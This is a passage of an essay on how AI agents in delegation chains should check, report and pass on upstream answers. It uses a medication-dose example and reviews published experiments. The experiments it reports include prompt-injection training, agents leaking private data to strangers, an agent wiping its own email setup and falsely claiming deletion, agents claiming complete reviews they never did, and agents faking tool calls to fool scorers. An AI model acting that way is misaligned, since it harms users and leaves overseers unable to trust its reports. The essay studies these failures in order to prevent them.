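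OpenAI's new list of risks has a similar gap. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the list covers manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with GPT, and harmful instructions from users or developers. In the dosage example, nobody manipulated anyone or gave a harmful instruction, and the error originated in Z's tool. If A ran on GPT, its failure to notice the error could count as a failure of GPT, but that category now covers both bad goals and ordinary mistakes. The previous version listed "execution errors" separately, and Mowshowitz would have kept the distinction. I think he is right, because bad goals and ordinary mistakes require such different precautions.

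Warnings need checking as well. Askell and colleagues advise Claude to be wary when text in a user's message claims the operator's authority, but less so if the text asks for more caution. This works well in a chat, where unnecessary caution usually just makes the answer less useful, but in a chain it can do more harm. If B wrongly reported that the patient must not have the painkiller, and A accepted this without checking because it seemed safer, the patient would spend the night in pain.

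### How developers train models to rank sources

Much of the training that teaches models to follow the written rules uses examples. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a letter to which the developer has added a line telling the assistant to do something else. The model writes several answers, and a grader, often another model, scores them against the rules. The best answer summarises the letter and does not act on the added line. Answers that obey the line or refuse to summarise the letter score low. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

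The examples must also include plenty of harmless text from the same kinds of source, because a model that learned to ignore everything in a tool result would be useless. OpenAI researchers described an early version of this method in 2024 and called it the "instruction hierarchy".

This kind of answer is fairly easy to score, because the developer knows which line it planted and can see whether the model obeyed it. A developer could plant wrong figures in the same way, but the training task would then have to contain evidence against them that the model could find. It would also need many correct figures, or the model might learn to flag every figure as wrong.

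A model may also learn to pass a test without learning the habit behind it. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science blog that it trained a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its tests of misbehaviour by agents. The model then misbehaved less on that test, but did no better on separate audits it had not been trained for. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably improved behaviour even in very different situations. These experiments concerned harmful conduct, not wrong units, so they don't show how a model would learn to check a dose. But they suggest that training on thousands of examples with "mg" swapped for "ml" might teach a model to catch only that error.

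Askell and colleagues have a related worry about narrow rules. If they trained Claude to always recommend professional help, even when this did not serve the person, Claude might generalise to caring more about covering itself than about the person's needs. The obvious rule for A, to end every answer with advice to ask a pharmacist, has this defect and would protect nobody on a busy evening.

The published experiments with wrong facts mostly test models that weren't specially trained to handle them. The agents that Yu, Lu and colleagues tested often acted on the false information they read. GPT-4o did catch most of Singh and Pawar's altered figures near their source, but they had asked it to look for suspicious claims, which nobody would have asked A to do.

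### The "Trust Paradox" experiment

Other tests concern what information an agent gives to another agent that asks politely. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,488 conversations between an agent that held sensitive information and one that needed help with a task. The 19 scenarios were set in a company, on a deep-sea expedition and in a colony on Mars. In an office scenario, the second agent was preparing a budget and needed only the team's total pay, but the first could also see names, salaries and home addresses. In another, an agent asked for an access code to repair part of a submarine.

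Xu and colleagues set the first agent's trust in the second to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. They then counted the share of conversations in which it disclosed more than the task required, which they call the over-exposure rate. These are the results with one of the three software frameworks they tried:

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
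| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

A higher trust setting was bound to produce more disclosure, because the setting worked partly by changing how strictly the agent refused requests and how much detail it gave. The differences between systems are more informative. At the lowest trust setting, DeepSeek disclosed too much in 12 per cent of conversations under one framework and in 37.9 per cent under another. A company that tests a model in one framework and deploys it in another may therefore learn very little from the test.

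Xu and colleagues offer weak evidence for the other half of the "paradox", that trust also makes agents better at their tasks. The success rates they give for Llama, about 0.05, 0.22 and 0.71, are identical to its over-exposure rates, and the chart they cite for success shows over-exposure. It is quite plausible that trusting agents get more done, but these numbers don't establish it.

Xu and colleagues tested two remedies, and both reduced leaks at the highest trust setting. The first divided the sensitive information among several agents, so that no single one could disclose all of it. The share of Llama's conversations that leaked something fell from 71 to 38 per cent at that setting, but rose from 5 to 15 per cent at the lowest. The second added a guardian agent that reviewed what the original agent was about to disclose, and the high-trust share fell to 36 per cent. These figures count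 even slight exposures as leaks.

The over-exposure rate was 41 per cent for ordinary requests that were urgent or outside the agent's usual job, and 20 per cent when someone impersonated a trusted party. Xu and colleagues think the attacks were easy to recognise. This fits training that concentrates on hostile text, and it is a problem for the carer, because a wrong dose doesn't look hostile.

Xu and colleagues count readiness to accept another agent's claims as part of trust, but their experiment scored only what the first agent disclosed. It did not measure whether agents check facts, so the score would have been the same if the second agent had invented the broken submarine.

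### Permissions that depend on a score

In *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) propose a mathematical scheme to resolve the paradox, but they do not test language models. In their scheme, a controller scores each agent on factual reliability, behaviour, role, social accountability and institutional oversight. It combines these into an overall score, and an agent keeps a permission only while its scores are high enough.

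Each score rises when the agent passes a check and falls when it fails one. A failure counts ω times as much as a success, and old results gradually lose weight. If an agent passes a fraction ρ of its checks, its score settles at

ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ))

With ω set to 3, an agent that passes 90 per cent of its checks scores 0.75, and one that passes 30 per cent scores about 0.13.

A low score for factual reliability also pulls down the other four. This is aimed at an agent that behaves agreeably to gain trust while its answers become worthless. Nipu and colleagues prove that if the reliability score drops to δ, the agent loses every permission whose required score is above κδ. The strength of this guarantee depends on κ, which is set by how the controller averages the scores. If it uses a harmonic mean with equal weights, κ is 5, so an agent is guaranteed to lose a permission that requires a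 score of 0.8 only once its reliability falls below 0.16. An averaging method that emphasizes the lowest score more brings κ close to 1, and a company can also set a separate minimum for reliability.

In simulations by Nipu and colleagues, the mathematical bounds held in 20,000 random draws, and an agent that turned bad lost its permissions within a few interactions. But their results assume that every score has an informative check behind it. For factual reliability, something must already test whether the agent's answers are right, and the dosage example has no such test.

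Even with a good check, the score would not help against rare errors. If B is wrong once in 10,000 answers, its reliability score with ω set to 3 is 0.9997. B would still have all its permissions, and deserve them, on the evening it passed on the wrong dose. Scores like this can keep unreliable agents out of a chain, but catching a reliable agent's occasional mistake requires checking the answer itself.

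### Agents that obeyed strangers

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested agents in more natural conditions. They gave six agents their own email accounts, file storage and access to a chat server, and let them run for two weeks. Each agent had an owner who set it up and controlled it. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

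The two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, did most of what a researcher who was not their owner asked, including listing and transferring files. They refused requests that looked plainly suspicious, such as one to hand over their configuration files. Doug also refused to arrange a meeting with its owner, but disclosed the owner's private email address in the process.

Ash, one of the Kimi agents, did worse. A researcher complained about lost emails and accused Ash of a breach of privacy, and Ash apologized. He then said time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash sent him 124 records, most of them unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine unrelated emails.

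Another agent, Jarvis, refused when someone asked directly for a social security number in its owner's mail. When the same person asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it, including the number, bank details and medical information. It seems to have noticed the danger in the direct request but not in the email it sent.

A ranking of sources can't prevent this by itself, because the agent also has to know who each source is. Anyone who writes to an agent in a chat can look like a user, and Anthropic's rules give users a fair amount of trust. The agents needed to verify both the person's identity and their story. Jarvis accepted a stranger's claim to be working on a project with its owner's knowledge, which it could have checked with a single message to the owner.

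Shapira and colleagues found that the agents constantly asked their owners for detailed instructions, even after being told to work on their own. The agents apparently asked when they didn't know how to do something, but much less often when they should have questioned whether to do it. Shapira and colleagues conclude that such agents can carry out defined tasks but can't reliably recognise when to hand over to a person.

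The study looked for individual failures and did not estimate how often they occur. The software was at an early stage, the models date from early 2026, and the agents resisted some attempts, including a request to help fake an email's sender. So the cases show what can go wrong, and newer agents may well do better on these particular tricks.

Ash was also involved in a case of unverified work. A researcher emailed it a made-up password, asked it to keep the password secret, and then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher twice approved a more drastic step, Ash wiped its own email setup and claimed the secret was gone. Its owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there.

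Honest reporting of this kind may be one of the easier habits to improve. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, strict instructions alone nearly eliminated false claims of success, but those tests involved tools that had failed. Ash's command worked but did not do what the researcher wanted, so Ash would have had to check the mailbox to discover the problem.

The next day, Ash posted its own account of the incident on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for deleting confidential information without authorisation, which it called credential theft. But the researcher had asked for the deletion, and the email still existed. The accusing agent had probably read Ash's post and had no access to the mailbox.

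## Which duties of verification agents should be trained to perform

Ash and its accuser could both easily have checked their claims, but nothing prompted them to. According to Tomašev and colleagues, safety training and system instructions set the limits of an agent's zone of indifference, so it complies with any request that doesn't clearly break a rule. They want to build in "dynamic cognitive friction", so that an agent notices when a request breaks no rule but is too ambiguous in its context, and then questions the sender or asks a person. Friction would stay low for routine work and rise with the stakes and the uncertainty.

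This proposal includes no experiments, and it covers requests, which travel down a chain, whereas the wrong dose came back up as an answer. Agents also accept many answers without scrutiny. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models through 1,920 trials, most of which included one faulty tool result. When the tool returned an error message, the agents treated the result as a problem 91.3 per cent of the time. When it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60 per cent, they did so 58.8 per cent of the time. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of trials where nothing was wrong, so some of the apparent detections were probably luck.

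Kraishan then told two of the models to check after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. Their detection of wrong values hardly changed (60.6 per cent without the instruction and 59.6 with it). Both were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now old, so newer agents may respond better. But X probably can't rely on one extra sentence in A's instructions to make A check doses. Either the developer has to train the model to check results, or X has to build the check into A.

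### What pharmacists and auditors have to check

Some professions, such as pharmacy, have long had rules for people who act on other people's work. The federal rules for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, require a review of each prescription before the patient receives the drug, including a check for incorrect doses. The pharmacist doesn't have to repeat the doctor's diagnosis. For strong painkillers and other controlled drugs, a federal regulation makes the doctor responsible for proper prescribing and gives the pharmacist a "corresponding responsibility", mainly to refuse prescriptions that have no legitimate medical purpose.

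In the English case *Prendergast v. Sam & Dee* (1989), the court put 25 per cent of the fault for a patient's brain damage on a doctor and 75 per cent on a pharmacist. The doctor had written a prescription for Amoxil, an antibiotic, so badly that the pharmacist read it as Daonil, a diabetes drug. The pharmacist asked nobody about it despite several clues. The dosage was wrong for Daonil, and the patient paid for the prescription, although people with diabetes got their medicine free.

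The lead auditor of a large group often depends on another firm's audit of a subsidiary. Under American standards for listed companies, the lead auditor can either supervise that work and take responsibility for it, or state in its report that another firm audited that part and how large the part was. An auditor who can't get enough evidence has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. If B followed the same rules, passing on C's figure without comment would mean that B vouched for it.

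The comparison is limited because a pharmacist who ignores these duties can lose a licence, while an agent has nothing to lose. The agent's good habits therefore have to come from training, and the threat of punishment can only work on the companies behind it.

### Checking before acting

An agent should check more carefully when a mistake would do more harm and when nobody could undo it. Tomašev and colleagues would let an agent automatically reassign a failed sub-task if its effects are reversible. If the effects are irreversible and the task is critical, the agent would have to stop at once or bring in a person.

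However, higher stakes don't always justify another check by the same checker. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves this for an agent that can act, decline, or pay for a check first. Suppose one dose in 10,000 is dangerous, A's only check gives the right verdict 80 per cent of the time, and declining means a 12-euro call to a pharmacist. If the possible harm is below about 30,000 euros, A should go ahead even if the dose fails the check. If it is above about 480,000 euros, A should call the pharmacist even if the dose passes. The check is pointless in both cases because the result wouldn't change what A should do. A check that is right 99 per cent of the time is useful from about 1,200 euros to almost 12 million, if it is cheap enough.

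Some evidence suggests that checking before acting works. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a tool that examines an agent's commands before they run. The tool caught 95.8 per cent of invalid commands but stopped 10 per cent of valid ones. The parts that checked only a command's syntax and whether the program it named existed caught half of the errors with no false alarms.

In *When Tools Lie* (2026), agents solving mathematical problems received corrupted results from their tools. They reached the right answer in 126 of the 128 trials in which they checked, and in 17 of the 36 in which they didn't. These figures may overstate the value of checking, because the corruption was temporary and some agents checked by running the same tool again. To test whether an agent checks in proportion to the stakes, a developer could plant the same wrong unit in a painkiller dose and in a cake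 recipe, and compare how often the agent catches each error.

The downstream agent also has to check that an answer suits its purpose, because the upstream agent often doesn't know that purpose. If C correctly returned the patient's total dose for the day and A presented it as the evening dose, the patient would get too much even though every agent had passed on a correct figure. A needs to know what the answer is for, and B can help only if A shares some of that information, which may reveal more about the patient.

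A developer can test this by planting answers that are true but don't fit the task. No published experiment seems to measure it separately from ordinary errors. Afoud and Wu's agent failed an accidental test of it in the run where it treated a person's name as a region.

### Passing on sources and doubts

A downstream agent can't check well if the upstream one has hidden the weak points. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), memory software for agents turned a casual, hedged remark that somebody was an administrator into a confident statement of fact with a date attached. Agents then gave that person unauthorised access. They relied on how confident the memory sounded, regardless of where it came from. So keeping C's name next to the dose would not be enough if B removed C's doubts about it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem when agents hand off work,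 where a fluent final answer hides weak evidence from the agent that is supposed to verify the answer.

A confidence score is a brief way to pass on a doubt, but *LProp* (2026) points out that it leaves out the alternatives a later agent would need to revise the judgement. A would learn much less from "80 per cent confident" than from "the source gave 5 with no unit". Full descriptions are more useful but take more compute, since every later agent has to read them.

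Agents can lose less information without writing longer summaries. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied rules that agents had worked out for themselves and then handed on several times. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and it disappeared when each agent summarised the original record instead. That requires access to the record, which B's owner may not want to share with A. A simple test of this duty is to plant a doubt at the start of a chain and see whether it reaches the end.

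### Reporting only the checks that were made

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, all small enough for the models to read in full. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8 per cent of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed its review was complete, and in another 27.5 per cent it didn't mention the gap.

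Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of them, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8 per cent. An agent that admits a gap lets the next person or agent know that some files still need reading, even though the admission doesn't find the defect. These scenarios were deliberately demanding, so ordinary reviews may have fewer gaps.

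Making agents delegate helped them cover more files but did little to make them more honest. Depending on the model, agents still concealed the gap in 83 to 100 per cent of the reviews that remained incomplete. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

An agent should name the unchecked points that affect how someone will use its answer, but not every unchecked point, because a list of twenty caveats can hide the one that matters. Developers can train agents to follow an absolute rule against claiming checks they did not make, since the rule has almost no downside. The other duties depend on this rule because one agent can't decide what to check if another gives a false account of its own checks.

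The rule has to cover exaggerated claims as well as invented ones. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found 56 claims in which an agent treated a limited check or an intermediate step as proof of more than it showed. One agent tested a plugin only with a stand-in for the real program, then reported that the plugin should start normally.

A developer can find such claims by comparing an agent's report with a log of what it did, but then needs to separate lies from mistakes. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) would count an agent as dishonest if it judged that a safety check had failed and reported a pass, but not if it had sincerely misread the result.

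### Stopping, asking and reporting the error

Detecting an error is of little use if the agent then carries on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In a third of the runs, an agent detected that something was wrong, but this never led to a response that removed the error.

When a check fails, an agent should use another source, ask someone who can answer, or stop. Tomašev and colleagues expect some reluctance to do this. A model that has learned to be agreeable may hesitate to challenge whoever gave it the task, just as junior staff in aviation and medicine sometimes stay silent about a senior colleague's mistake. Stopping can also do harm, for example by leaving a patient in pain while they wait for a painkiller. A developer can test whether an agent performs this duty by making a check fail and watching what the agent does.

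How a tool fails also affects whether an agent invents an answer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6 and 26 per cent of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident, invented answer. Faults that returned part of the data led to the most invented answers, up to 38 per cent, but when a tool refused outright, agents mostly reported the failure. A second model that checked the agent's work against the tools' outputs reduced the number of invented answers.

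An agent that finds an error should also tell the upstream party. If C has the wrong unit for one patient, it may have the wrong unit for many others that evening, and A may be the first to notice. From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to tell component makers about vulnerabilities they find. But reports take time to investigate, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that a dishonest client could report false failures to ruin a competitor's reputation. A report should therefore include the original answer and the reason for thinking it wrong.

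No published experiment seems to study agents reporting errors to another company's agent. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) comes closest, with an experiment that put one misbehaving agent into teams playing a cooperative cooking game. Over 720 rounds, a team's ability to cope depended on whether a single message named both the culprit and the fault. Heo and colleagues recommend directing suspicion at particular agents instead of making every agent more suspicious.

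### What A and B would do

With these duties, the main version of the dosage example would go roughly like this:

1. A asks B for the evening dose in milligrams and for its source, and explains that a carer is about to measure it out.
2. B gets "5 ml" from C. It sends A the original answer, names C, and says that it has not compared the dose with the prescription.
3. A reads the strength of the liquid from the label and calculates that 5 millilitres contains 100 milligrams, which is outside the normal range.
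4. Because nobody can take back an overdose, A doesn't present 5 millilitres as the dose. It tells the carer that it could not confirm the dose, shows her the calculation, and gives her the pharmacist's number.
5. A sends the calculation to B. B forwards it to Z, stops using C for doses until someone has fixed the fault, and warns the other agents to which it gave C's doses that evening.

Z has to act on the report because C is an ordinary program and can't reconsider its answers. The carer loses a few minutes on the phone.

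In the variant where C returns only the number 5, B must not add "ml". B could read Z's documentation, find that C reports in milligrams, and cite that. If B can't find the unit, it should report that it has no usable dose, because A might fill in the missing unit if given an incomplete answer. When A is reordering medicine, it can ask the patient to confirm that they want twenty times the usual quantity, and it needs less caution if the pharmacy allows cancellations.

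Agents that perform these duties can still miss errors. If C returns 5 milligrams for a patient whose prescription is for 4, the dose passes A's range check. B's note that nobody has compared the dose with the prescription would give A a reason to compare them, but A can do that only if it can get the prescription.

### How to train the duties

A developer can train most of these habits in simulated chains by using tasks with known answers and altering some of the upstream outputs. The developer rewards the agent for catching and reporting an altered output, penalizes it heavily for acting on one, and penalizes it slightly for each unnecessary check or question.

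*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) uses a similarly lopsided reward. In one example, an agent receives -7.42 for answering before it has enough evidence, but only a small time penalty for taking one step too many. This works because the simulator can calculate exactly what the agent should believe at each point. Developers will rarely be able to calculate this for real tasks, but they do know which errors they have planted.

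Planted errors have to be common enough for the agent to learn from them, which can make it too suspicious. If one real dose in 10,000 is dangerous and the developer alters one in five, errors are 2,000 times as common in training as in real use. The developer can compensate by dividing the penalty for missing an error by 2,000. An overdose that causes 100,000 euros of harm then counts as 50 euros in training, and the expected harm per answer remains 10 euros.

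The planted errors also need to vary. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) simulates tool errors during training instead of using a fixed set, so the training continues to target the agent's current weaknesses.

Training agents to check more often may achieve little if their checks are poor. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, found that ten agents checked their own finished work almost every time, but detected only 61 per cent of wrong solutions and repaired only 49 per cent of those they detected. When an agent found no error, its solution was right only about half the time.

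Luo and colleagues then let a weaker model complete a first attempt before a stronger model took over to check and repair it. They kept the runs that ended correctly and trained the weaker model only on the stronger model's part. The weaker model's success rate rose by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. This was 4 to 9 points better than training on complete runs by the stronger model. Those runs contained the stronger model's mistakes instead of the weaker one's.

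Other results are encouraging but mostly concern errors that are immediately apparent. Kraishan cites PALADIN, a system in which training raised the rate of recovery from tool errors from 24 to 90 per cent. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), a trained model corrected 41.4 per cent of failed tool calls at its next step, compared with 27.2 per cent for the untrained version.

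Training can also reduce needless checks. *VeriCUA* (2026) trained a model that judges the work of computer-using agents and can investigate further when unsure. After training, the judge tried to investigate in 4.3 per cent of cases, down from 5.7, and agreed with a program that tested the actual outcome 81.4 per cent of the time, up from 77.8.

No one seems to have trained an agent to catch plausible wrong answers from another company's agent and measured both the errors it catches and the needless questions it asks. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) comes fairly close. It trains models alongside one peer that is always right and one that is always wrong, so they can learn from past answers which peer to believe. But B's record is nearly perfect, so it would not help A spot the one wrong dose.

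The grader used to train a verification agent must be independent of the agent and have access to more than its final report. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts which looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review, or did not disclose what they had left out, in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews.

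A log helps the grader only if the agent can't alter it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts. According to the evaluation group METR, whose findings Smyth and colleagues cite, at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked tool calls.

Independence also matters after training. Afoud and Wu require that a separate component give the verdict and that the controlling software enforce it, so the agent can't ignore a rejection. After a fixed number of rejections, the agent must decline the task and identify the stage that failed.

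### Objections to trained duties

If every agent checks everything, much of the work is wasted, and each agent may check carelessly because it expects the next one to catch mistakes. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that models start to go along with the group instead of working out their own answer when there are about two peers. The experiment only told models about peers and didn't let agents talk to each other, so real chains may behave differently. The remedy is to give each agent the checks it is best placed to make. B should preserve the source, and A should check the dose against its use. If B also says which checks it made, A has less reason to repeat them or to assume that B made the rest.

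Too much checking can also make an agent useless. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) tested this in a game where agents must combine their answers into a password to escape. They can pay to check a teammate's part. A wrong password kills the agent that offers it, but if nobody offers one, the game eliminates an agent at random. Four of the six models checked a consistently reliable teammate about 60 to 85 per cent less than when they had no memory of earlier games. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking almost six times per game. It did worst in every scenario where the teammate sometimes failed, and 99 per cent of its deaths came from indecision.

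Chen's rules made waiting dangerous, whereas a carer can usually phone a pharmacist. But people may switch off an agent's checks if it raises false alarms too often. If an agent gives 200 valid commands a day, Althoubi's full check would interrupt it about 20 times.

That is a reason to start with checks that almost never raise false alarms. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) combined fixed checks of this kind with repairs, and raised task success from 52 to 73 per cent over 120 runs without making any correct run fail. A can ask fewer questions about B as B builds up a good record, but A should still multiply every dose by the strength of the liquid.

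Leaving people to catch the worst errors would be a poor alternative. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study of 73 experienced users of agents, found that the failures users rated as most severe were also those they considered hardest to notice.

Another objection is that a checker can't judge work by an agent more capable than itself. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) provide some support for this in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They gave ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 requests that each built on the previous work. The agents completed 51 per cent of the chains on average. Cuadron and Gupta also asked models whether finished code was correct, and the models were right only 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

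But a simple outside test helped. When the agents learned only that their work had failed, and got one chance to repair it, they completed 59 per cent of the chains. They repaired between a tenth and a third of their mistakes when told only of the failure, and between a quarter and a half when told which test had failed, though some repairs broke other parts of the code. A checker therefore doesn't have to be as capable as the producer if it has independent evidence, such as a test or the label on a bottle. There may be no such evidence for a legal opinion or strategic advice, and a weaker agent should then say that it could not check the work.

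Companies might also use a trained duty to deflect blame. X could argue that it chose a model trained to check doses, so the fault lies with the model or its developer. It could also add a confirmation button and blame the carer, who would become a moral crumple zone. Neither argument should succeed by itself. X decided to sell an assistant that answers questions about painkillers, and could have tested whether it catches a wrong unit. Using a model trained to check doses is one way for X to meet its own duty of care, and if the model's checks prove unreliable, X needs another way.

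### Should training set the legal standard of care?

A court should not automatically find X careless when A fails to do something its model's developer trained it to do. If courts did this, a developer could reduce everyone's liability by training fewer good habits. American courts have faced this problem with companies' internal safety rules. Many accept these rules as evidence of what a careful company would do, but don't treat them as the legal standard, partly because that would punish companies for setting themselves high standards.

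Following common practice shouldn't protect X from liability either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Radios were not yet common on tugs, but the court still held the owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". X could likewise be careless for leaving out a unit check that costs a cent, even if no assistant on the market did one.

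Experiments on duties that agents are trained to perform can show a court which precautions were practical and what they cost. Companies could also present results from their own tests with planted errors. *AgentCheck* (2026) offers a tool that feeds an agent a faulty tool result and retests the agent after a repair, but it warns that passing shows only that the agent coped with one fault in one situation.

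Such testing is still uncommon. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that software for building agents rarely lets developers introduce faults on purpose. It also cites a finding that only 7 to 8 per cent of tests in open-source agent projects cover qualities such as security, performance and resilience. A passed test is therefore weak proof that a company was careful, but a company that sells medical advice will find it hard to defend itself if it has never tested its checks with a deliberately wrong dose.

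The duties also differ in how well they would work as legal rules. A court or regulator could forbid reports of checks that nobody made, because a log can show whether a check took place. But how much checking is proportionate depends on the case, as it did for the pharmacist who misread Amoxil. In the dosage example, the question is whether a careful developer would have made A calculate the dose in milligrams, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the model inside A had learned to do so unprompted.
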